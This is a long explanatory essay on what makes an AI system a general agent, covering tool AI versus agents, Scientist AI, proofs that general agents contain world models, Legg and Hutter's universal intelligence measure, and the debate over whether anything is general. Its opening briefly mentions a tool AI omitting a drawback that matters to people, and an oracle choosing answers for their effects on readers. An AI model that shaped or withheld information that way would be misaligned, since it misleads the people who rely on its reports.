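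An accurate answer can be presented in many ways. There may be only one correct probability that an operation will succeed, but a patient might agree to the operation after reading one accurate paragraph about it and refuse after reading another. A forum comment in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* discusses a medical report so frightening that it causes the death it predicts. The commenter suggests that a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how it presents it. But Karnofsky's tool still has to select what to include in its summary, and Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that it might leave out a drawback that matters to people. Scientist AI has less room for such choices because its basic output is a number.

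| Proposal | General knowledge | General influence | General decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Yes, if it can answer in many domains | Yes, through its readers | Only if it selects answers for their effects |
| Tool AI | Yes, if it can plan in many domains | Yes, through users who take its advice | Works out decisions but leaves them to the user |
| Scientist AI | Yes, if the research plan succeeds | Yes, if people act on its probabilities | No, by design |

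If Scientist AI worked as planned, it would make no decisions about outcomes, and in that sense it would not be a general agent. Having only one type of action would not be the reason, because an oracle that chose its answers for their effects would also have only one type, yet it could make decisions about anything its readers could change. Attaching a robot arm to Scientist AI would not make it a general agent, just as a telephone would not have made AlphaGo one.

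Tool AI is harder to classify because finding the best action for a user may require planning across domains, but the user still supplies the goal and makes the final choice. Together, the user and the tool can make general decisions, even if the user could not have found the plan and the tool would never have acted on it.

### From tools to agents

Gwern argues that systems limited to giving answers tend to turn into agents, partly for economic reasons. People usually want results, not just advice. A driver who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach the destination. Waiting for human approval also slows a system down. If approval takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of trading. Human checks can eventually do more harm than good. In chess matches between teams that combined people and programs, the people at first contributed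 a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost them games.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend this change itself. If someone asks it for the plan that makes the best use of all their resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

Gwern's second reason is that the ability to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. Such a system can select the most informative data, decide which experiment to run next and spend longer on harder problems. And since an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This last argument applies to the best possible systems, not the ones that training will produce, and Gwern grants that an agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting is unhelpful.

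A more serious difficulty is that many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A system can make these choices to improve its accuracy without preferring any outcome in the world. Choices about experiments do affect the world, but Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments, without an agent that pursues the discovery. Another reply is that models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and developers can build agents around the resulting predictor.

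Neither reply removes the economic pressure, and Bengio and colleagues do not expect everyone to resist it. They suggest using Scientist AI to estimate how likely an agent's proposed actions are to cause harm. They also acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. The user would supply the goal, and Scientist AI would supply nearly all the knowledge. If this worked, Scientist AI would already have had most of what a general decision-maker needs, even though it made no decisions itself.

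The economic argument has held up well. Language models began as predictors of text, and developers have since trained them to carry out tasks and connected them to computers. By 2026 agents had become a standard product. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

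The argument about intelligence is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues found transfer after reinforcement learning, which supports Gwern's view that learning by trial and error makes systems more capable. But they rewarded their model for solving mathematical problems correctly, so it became more capable without having to pursue any goal in the outside world.

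## A formal definition: reaching many goals in one environment

A system can know about many domains without making decisions in any of them, as Scientist AI would if it worked. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, in at least one simple kind of environment, an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of how the environment works. For the proof, they defined a general agent, roughly, as one that reaches every goal in a large set almost as reliably as the best possible agent could.

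### States, goals and failure rates

The environment in their definition is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of actions, at least two. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. These probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state the environment is in, and it can get from any state to any other with some sequence of actions. Nothing in the environment marks one state as better than another, so the goals have to be specified separately.

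A simple goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually (with no deadline). A longer goal puts several simple goals in order, and the agent has to achieve each of these sub-goals before starting the next. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

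Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a sequence of actions, each of which must have the right result, while reporting the fault is a single sub-goal. If the repair takes three steps, the whole goal has a depth of three. Suppose the robot has to commit to one option, each repair step works 80% of the time, and the chance of finding an engineer is 60%. The repair would succeed about 51% of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>), so the best possible agent would look for the engineer.

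Real agents sometimes choose worse. The failure rate, δ (delta), is the largest share of the best possible success rate that an agent may lose. An agent with failure rate δ satisfies

Pr(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible Pr(success))

for every goal of depth n or less. Richens and colleagues call this a bounded goal-conditioned agent. If δ is 0.1, the robot has to succeed at least 54% of the time, so it cannot choose the repair. If δ is 0.2, then 48% is enough and either choice is acceptable. "Failure rate" is a slightly misleading name, since a robot with a δ of zero would still fail 40% of the time here.

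### What an agent's bets reveal

Theorem 1 applies to agents that never choose at random. If such an agent has failure rate δ for all goals up to depth n, its choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment. The error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| Largest possible error | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
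| P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper makes the possible error ten times smaller. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it can do this for very deep goals. An agent may still know little about rare events. If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error for an event that happens 1% of the time could be 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

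The proof relies on goals that work like bets. Suppose the robot can try to turn a stiff valve, which opens with an unknown probability P on each attempt. The robot must press a green or red button, then try the valve ten times. It reaches its goal if it pressed green and the valve opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the valve opens more than k times. The robot cannot change P, so its only important decision is which button to press.

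If P is 0.3, the valve will open at most twice with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect robot therefore presses red when k is 2 and green when k is 3. Someone who sees it switch at 3 can divide by the ten attempts and estimate P as 0.3, without watching the robot touch the valve. A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button would reduce its chance of success by much more than a tenth. With a δ of 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, turning the valve and getting the required result, and the button adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Deeper goals give better estimates because more attempts locate the switching point more precisely.

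An agent that aims only at the next step needs no such model. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues proved this for agents that are perfect at every goal about the next state but may be hopeless at anything longer. Such an agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. Suppose a robot always pulls a door rather than pushing it. It would make the same choice whether pulling works 90% of the time and pushing 80%, or pulling works 9% of the time and pushing 8%. The robot needs to know which action is better, but not how well either one works.

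Theorem 2 allows for machines like Genghis, Rodney Brooks's walking robot, which react to their immediate circumstances. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no other. Theorem 1 counts against extending this idea to agents that can reach many distant goals. Developers may be able to train such an agent without deliberately giving it a model, but it will end up with one anyway. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

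### Reading a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then offered the agents bets and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

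With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 200, it was 0.155 and 0.031. For comparison, an action with five equally likely results produces each of them with probability 0.2. Increasing the depth reduced the error much more for the most experienced agents, presumably because the least experienced agents had wrong beliefs about the environment, and measuring those beliefs more precisely could not correct them.

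All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the condition of Theorem 1. The method still worked because they did well enough on average. The experiment is good evidence that someone can read a model from an agent's choices. But because these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, the experiment is no evidence that agents without an explicit model acquire one. We have to rely on the proof for that.

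### Few actions and many goals

A system with very few types of action can be general under this definition. The theorem requires only two actions, since an agent with one would have nothing to decide. A thermostat has two, turning the heat on and off, but fails because it pursues a single goal. Another controller for the same heater might accept any goal about the room, such as letting it cool to 15 degrees and then warming it to 21, three times in a row. It could meet the definition with the same two actions. A machine with fifty types of action would fail if it could use each for only one purpose.

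The definition also compares an agent only with the best agent that has the same actions. A robot without arms is compared with the best possible armless robot, so lacking arms does not raise its failure rate. But Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get to any state through some sequence of actions, so its reach, in the sense used earlier, covers the whole environment. A few types of action are enough for generality here because the agent can combine them to get anywhere.

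The definition does require a wide range of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much we can learn about an environment from an agent that pursues a single goal perfectly. Their agent maximises a fixed reward, and they treat all possible environments as equally likely at first. Knowing the agent's action in every state then provides exactly as many bits of information about the environment as the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 46 bits. That is just enough to specify one of the five actions for each state, whereas a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one goal while its behaviour reveals very little about its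 environment.

Harwood and colleagues also object that the class of goals in Theorem 1 "feels unnatural". The bets are odd, since hardly anyone wants a valve to open at most three times in ten. They can be defended as only a test, which an agent able to reach every goal up to depth n would pass. But an agent could also pass it without being able to do much else, because the proof uses only about n bets for each transition, out of all the goals up to depth n that the definition covers.

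*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that even simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between the valve opening on r attempts in a row and staying shut on s attempts in a row. A machine that could handle only these bets would contain an accurate model of its environment but might be unable to plan a route across a room. A world model is therefore necessary for this kind of generality but not sufficient. Richens and colleagues' more hopeful interpretation is that training on a few simple tasks could give an agent all the knowledge it needs for the rest. The agent would still need a way to plan with that knowledge.

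The definition is also relative to an environment, which can be tiny. One of Cifuentes's examples has five positions in a row and two actions, moving left and moving right. An agent that could reach every goal in this environment would be as general as the definition allows, although most people would call it narrow. An agent that was general in the sense that AlphaGo is not would need an environment whose states included telephones and sleeping opponents as well as positions on a board. To reach goals that involved all of these, it would have to know how they affect one another.

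### Imperfect agents and partial models

Richens and colleagues point out that, for any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. But perhaps no imperfect agent can keep the same δ at every depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for imperfect agents that respond only to the current state and the goal, without remembering earlier events. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse than that rate on some deep enough goal.

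Small losses can build up quickly. Suppose each additional sub-goal reduces an agent's success rate, relative to the best possible rate, by 1%. At depth 101 the agent succeeds at 0.99<sup>101</sup>, or 36%, of the best possible rate. For P = 0.5, the error bound is then about 0.12, its minimum for this agent. At greater depths the agent's failures outweigh the benefit of making more attempts. Theorem 1 still holds for each particular n and δ, but it guarantees less about imperfect agents than one might expect.

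Lu and colleagues conclude that general agents are not universal, and that we should check their knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may depend heavily on a few steps, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product, and can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. For each transition, they consider only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. Their error bound falls faster with depth than the one in Theorem 1, but not to zero. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, it never gets below about 0.03. Because their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but, unlike Richens and colleagues' method, cannot be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

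Another way to allow for uneven performance is to use averages. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of bets, and proves that the model we can recover from its choices is accurate on average. This is closer to what happened in Richens and colleagues' experiment. Nayebi emphasises that the choice of tasks determines what the agent has to know, because no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

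How much an agent must know also depends on the actions available to it. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) considered agents that do well on most tasks from some range, using only actions that reliably have their intended results. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues proved that such an agent must have an accurate model of what its usable actions do, but the proof does not require it to know anything about the others. An agent with fewer types of action can therefore need to know less and still be general in Richens and colleagues' sense.

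### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent doesn't know the complete state of its environment, as people rarely do. Two rooms might look identical to a robot, though a lever opens the door in one and does nothing in the other. If the robot can't tell which room it is in, its chance of opening the door is a mixture of the two cases, and we can learn only the mixture from its bets. Nayebi concludes that good performance in a partly hidden environment does not, in general, determine the transition probabilities, but does require a certain kind of memory. For example, if the robot came through a red corridor that leads only to the room with the working lever, and its goals depend on the lever, it has to remember that it came that way.

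Cifuentes appears to reach the opposite conclusion and proves a version of Theorem 1 that holds even if the agent sees nothing. The conclusions differ because Cifuentes states goals in terms of the environment's true state, which an agent can reach without noticing. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually try the valve ten times, but it can press the right button at the start only if it knows how likely the valve is to open. If the goals concerned what the robot observes, a blind robot could do as well as possible while knowing nothing, and the theorem would fail. The theorem might also fail if slower success counted for less, because moving at random might no longer be the best strategy.

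Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing about its environment.

### One fixed world

Newell and Simon's account of general intelligent action allowed for limits of speed, but the goals in Theorem 1 have no time limit. An agent that takes a century to find the engineer succeeds as fully as one that takes a minute. Mistakes also matter less than they do in real life, where dropping a vase or missing a fire alarm might permanently close off part of the environment. Here, every state is reachable from every other, so no action can have that effect.

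Theorem 1 is about what an agent does, regardless of how it produces its actions. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan. A robot that looked up every action in an enormous table, as Block's conversation machine looks up its replies, could meet the definition and would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. The definition therefore cannot distinguish an agent that uses a general method from one that uses a large enough table.

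The definition also doesn't require an agent to learn. The robot has to choose a button before its first attempt at the valve, so it must already know how the valve behaves, either from experience or because someone built the knowledge in. An agent that could never learn anything new might therefore meet the definition, and an agent new to the environment would fail even if it could master any goal after a week of practice.

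Other definitions also require an agent to cope with different environments. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, for example, Zhu (2026) describes a generalist agent as one that performs many tasks across many environments, such as different homes, shops and offices, while seeing only part of each. By combining Theorem 1 with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to an environment can take more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the state of an environment includes the weather and the reading on a barometer. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how the two change together, even if it doesn't know whether one causes the other. But if somebody breaks the barometer, the agent needs to know that the barometer does not affect the weather.

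## Success in every computable environment, and the claim that nothing is general

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Legg and Hutter had earlier varied the environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they proposed scoring an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, each with its own goal. They started from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a wording they settled on after surveying some 70 definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

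It is hard to imagine a wider range than every computable environment. But the agent's results still have to be combined into one score, and every way of combining them gives some environments more weight than others. The choice of weights largely determines which agents look general. It also matters for the more recent claim that nothing is general, including people.

### Adding up the environments

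In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent sends the environment an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. In another, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns about five times as much as resting for both turns would.

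Nobody tells the agent the rules, just as an experimenter cannot tell a rat what to do and has to guide it with food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent may do badly just because it hasn't worked out the task.

An environment is computable if a program can work out its responses or, where chance is involved, their probabilities. Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence that the physical universe falls outside this class. There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore give simpler environments more weight. They measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A very short program can print a trillion zeros by repeating one instruction, while a typical random string has no description much shorter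 than itself.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is then

Υ = Σ 2<sup>−K</sup> × V,

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1, and the sum covers all computable environments. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a polynomial can produce the same four numbers followed by 58. Under these weights, agents that expect simple patterns score higher on average, but they can still fail in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man gives you a $10 note each time you answer "yes" but, unknown to you, will shoot and kill you if you say it in the 13th round. Saying "yes" in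 that round is still the intelligent choice, given what you know.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight. One could also accept the razor as advice for an agent working out which environment it is in, and still doubt that simple environments should count for more when we measure how broad the agent is.

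### Whether the score measures breadth

Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 3, 5 and 8. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.125** | **0.096** |

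The specialist gets the higher score although it is useless in two of the three environments. The generalist would have to earn more than 0.78 in every environment to beat it. A specialist in the most complex environment, however, would score only 0.004. With so few environments, handling the simplest one affects the score more than handling most of them.

A defender of the measure can reply that the real sum has infinitely many terms, and that the specialist earns nothing in nearly all of them. This is a good reply, but having infinitely many terms doesn't guarantee that the generalist scores higher. If we added one environment for each K from 9 upwards, their combined weight would be only 0.004, and the generalist's score would rise to 0.098. Thirteen more environments with a K of 8, however, would put the generalist ahead. So the result depends on the combined weight of the environments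 that the specialist can't handle. That weight can be large, because each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight but allows up to twice as many programs.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, with a very simple learning program. The program records which rewards followed each action, repeats the most rewarding action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit regularities in many simple environments where Deep Blue can do nothing, so it gets the higher score. A version that remembers one step further back also masters the up-and-down game, and a version that plans two steps ahead learns to climb the slide.

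This ranking is sensible, but the weighting can give almost no weight to domains that people care about. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>, so even perfect play could add no more than that to an agent's score. Programs for chemistry or human conversation would presumably be much longer. An algorithm that was good at finding patterns in short sequences might therefore outscore a person, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Legg and Hutter accepted this possibility. They described the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes information from the senses, and thought that only experiments could show how well people would do.

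The score does not depend on how many types of action an agent has. Two signals are enough for the up-and-down game and the slide, and an environment in which the same two signals steer a robot arm is another term in the sum. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It could do this with only two signals, but no computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general.

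The score also does not depend on how an agent produces its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an agent can come as close as we like to any achievable score by looking up its early actions in a large enough table. Block's conversation machine worked in much the same way. Legg and Hutter had already responded to Block's objection, saying that they do not care how an agent works inside if it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

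### The choice of reference machine

The same program can be longer in one computer language than in another, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. If 10 bits are enough to translate between two machines, switching from one to the other changes K by at most 10. That difference is trivial for a string with a K of a million, but it can change an environment's weight in the sum by a factor of 1,024.

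Suppose a different reference machine gives the first environment in the table a K of 8 and the third a K of 3. The generalist still scores 0.096, but the specialist's score falls from 0.125 to 0.004. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be with an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that weighting, an agent that happens to make the right first move scores more than 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, regardless of its abilities in other environments. Even AIXI can score less than 0.001 if it was designed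 for a different reference machine.

Even an agent that does nothing can get nearly the highest possible score if the machine gives most of the weight to an environment where rewards continue until the agent acts, then stop forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They agree that machines like these are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid such choices by considering how easily machines can simulate one another and looking for a stable average. He found that no such average exists.

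One way to compare agents without weights is to call one broader than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For ordinary domains, this comparison works wherever we draw the boundaries. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another in this sense across all computable environments, so even AIXI is no broader than an agent that does nothing. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's action forever and gives the second agent nothing, and another that does the reverse.

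### The case for dropping the word

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept of general intelligence as "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation that people are general only across the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they cannot. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, of whom LeCun is one, develop the argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

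1. People do well only at the kinds of task that mattered for their survival, and they think they are general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.
2. No system with finite resources can do well at every task, and a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do them better.
3. Any definition of general intelligence therefore either demands the impossible or covers a limited set of tasks, in which case it does not define anything general.
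4. A goal for AI research should be feasible, consistent and measurable.
5. Researchers should therefore stop aiming for general intelligence and build systems that can quickly learn useful specialised skills.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains, so none of the above is scepticism about how capable AI can become.

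### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues support their claim about finite resources with the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns predictions about cases a learner has not seen. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* explains that the theorem assumes every possible function from inputs to outputs is equally likely to be the true one.

Suppose a forager has tested a hundred mushrooms of one kind, all of them poisonous, and now finds two more. Each new mushroom is either edible or poisonous, which gives four possibilities. The table shows how many she would classify correctly under each of two rules.

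| What the mushrooms are | Rule: both are poisonous | Rule: the first is edible, the second poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 0 | 1 |
| Edible, poisonous | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous, edible | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

The other two rules, "both are edible" and "the first is poisonous, the second edible", also average one right out of two. If all four possibilities are equally likely, no method of prediction can do better than any other, and the hundred earlier mushrooms don't help.

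Real mushrooms of the same kind usually have the same chemistry, so the possibilities are not equally likely and experience helps. If each new mushroom has a 90% chance of matching the earlier ones, the forager will average 1.8 right out of two by predicting that both are poisonous and only 0.2 by predicting that both are edible.

Most mathematically possible functions have no pattern for a learner to find. In the physical world, however, the same laws apply everywhere, nearby things tend to be alike, and most objects last long enough to be worth learning about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that most things in nature have a stable structure, which should leave patterns that a neural network can learn.

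His example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An average protein could in principle fold in about 10<sup>300</sup> ways. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science. If every possible shape had been equally likely for every protein, the known structures would have been no help in predicting the rest.

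The theorem therefore rules out a system that does better than chance on average across all possible worlds, but it doesn't rule out one that is general in ours. *What are the no free lunch theorems?* likewise replies that an AI has to perform well in only one universe. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem also doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally.

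### Dividing finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't assume all functions are equally likely. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. A system that uses all its energy on a few tasks should do better at those tasks.

But this assumes that tasks cannot share training. Suppose a system has 100 units of training to spend on ten tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, each gets 10 units. If 60 units go into skills that help with every task, such as reading or planning, each task benefits from those 60 plus 4 of its own. With a million tasks, each would still benefit from the 60 shared units. The experiments in which training on mathematics improved a model's performance in other domains suggest that tasks can share some training.

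Sharing a network can also make performance on each task worse, because the tasks compete for space. Goldfeder and colleagues cite research on this effect, called "negative transfer". They add that many large models achieve their breadth by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. That may be true, but a system can be general even if its parts are not, as Drexler argued about his collection of services.

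A specialist will therefore often beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's task. However, *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* points out that this does not establish how much better the specialist will be, and that specialists could be combined into one larger system. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that one AI should not both fold proteins and fold laundry. They may well be right about those two tasks, since it is hard to think of a plan that needs both. Their argument is weaker when a plan draws on several domains, as in the chemical plant example, which required combining facts about prices and reactions.

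### Chess, sonar and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of human specialisation is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess, and that mathematicians once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that people can't echolocate well, though many animals can.

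These examples show that people are far from the best possible performers at many tasks, but Newell and Simon's definition does not require perfect performance. Unlike the gadget, Carlsen can also learn a new card game, negotiate a contract and find his way around an unfamiliar city.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and write that people are "completely incapable of performing tasks outside this narrow range", where the range is the tasks that matter to human existence. If the range includes only what helped our ancestors survive, the claim is false, as the Mars probes in Yudkowsky's argument show. If it includes everything people have since learned to do, it isn't narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe people as able to learn "a wide range of incredible things" quickly.

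Hassabis responded to the chess example on X in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. He also emphasised people's ability to build tools, which I think is a good reply especially to the example of the gadget. Someone who wants to win at chess can build or buy a chess computer and copy its moves, just as people who needed to find submarines invented sonar. AlphaGo could not do this kind of cross-domain planning.

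The claim about blind spots is harder to assess. Every task on LeCun's list is one that people can imagine, describe and often build a machine to do, so the list can't show that there are tasks beyond our imagination. A better argument comes from counting. Most possible functions are so complicated that nobody could ever write one down. People know that these functions exist but can't think about any of them individually. They lose little by being unable to learn them, though, because no other learner could find a pattern in them either. A more worrying blind spot would be a pattern in the world that some other kind of mind could easily use. People may have many of these, but we can't tell how many from the number of possible functions.

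### General and universal

Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, concerns performance across all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general" for a system whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which would make them general in this sense. He accepts the no-free-lunch theorem and agrees that any finite system must specialise to some degree.

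The distinction is useful, but if the comparison with Turing machines showed that people are general, it would show the same of a laptop with nothing installed. Unlike the laptop, a person can find a suitable method without being given one. Human achievements in chess, science and aviation are better evidence of that ability than a theorem about what machines can compute.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not accept that brains are obviously equivalent to Turing machines, but they argue that equivalence would make no difference, because people with finite memory, time and attention can deal with only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. This is certainly true, since a task that depended on 300 yes-or-no features and followed no pattern would be far too large for anyone to memorise.

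But no animal or machine could learn such a task either. If that shows that people are not general, then nothing physical could be, and the word would no longer distinguish a person from a thermostat. The fraction of all possible problems that a system can handle is a poor measure of the difference between them, because it is close to zero for both. A person can handle far more of the problems that actually arise, which is the range Newell and Simon had in mind when they wrote of "any real situation".

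### General relative to a range of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system general without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. His definition has nine requirements, including breadth, learning, transfer between tasks and the ability to combine tasks. A system can meet them for one distribution of tasks and fail them for another.

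One of his theorems shows why the distribution matters. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and zero on the hundredth. If all the tasks come up equally often, it averages 0.891. If a critic can choose the distribution, he can pick one in which only the hundredth task comes up, and the average is then zero. The highest average that can be guaranteed for all distributions is the agent's score on its worst task. Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell work similarly, by giving nearly all the weight to one environment.

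Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose the standard is to succeed on 95% of tasks, and an agent succeeds on all of them. If 6% of the tasks are replaced with one that it always fails, the agent no longer meets the standard. Majumdar's proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate the standard allows, 5% here, although he describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small. A small change can disqualify only an agent that barely meets the standard.

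A claim that a system is general must specify the tasks it covers, and those tasks must differ from one another in ways that matter if "general" is to have something like its ordinary meaning. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative uses distributions that each contain a single task. If the only task were chess, Deep Blue could meet his breadth requirement, which is only a high success rate on whatever tasks there are.

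With that condition, the word "general" is still usable even though it is relative. A general hospital treats a wide range of medical conditions but doesn't treat animals, and its name is not a contradiction. This undermines Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a definition covering a limited set of tasks cannot define anything general. They reject definitions based on human abilities or economically valuable work on these grounds. Such definitions may be vague or too focused on people, but they can be consistent if they specify which tasks they cover.

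Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition for a different reason, that no finite system could perform strongly across so many environments. But the definition gives a scale rather than a pass mark, so agents can have higher or lower scores without any of them reaching the top. The dependence on the reference machine is a more serious problem, and so is the difficulty of measuring anything. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating an agent's score by testing it on a large random sample of programs, which would require a substitute for K that computers can calculate. (Goldfeder and colleagues also quote them as calling human intelligence "far too limited". In the original, the phrase describes the view that a machine is intelligent only if it has properties we associate with human intelligence.)

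### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

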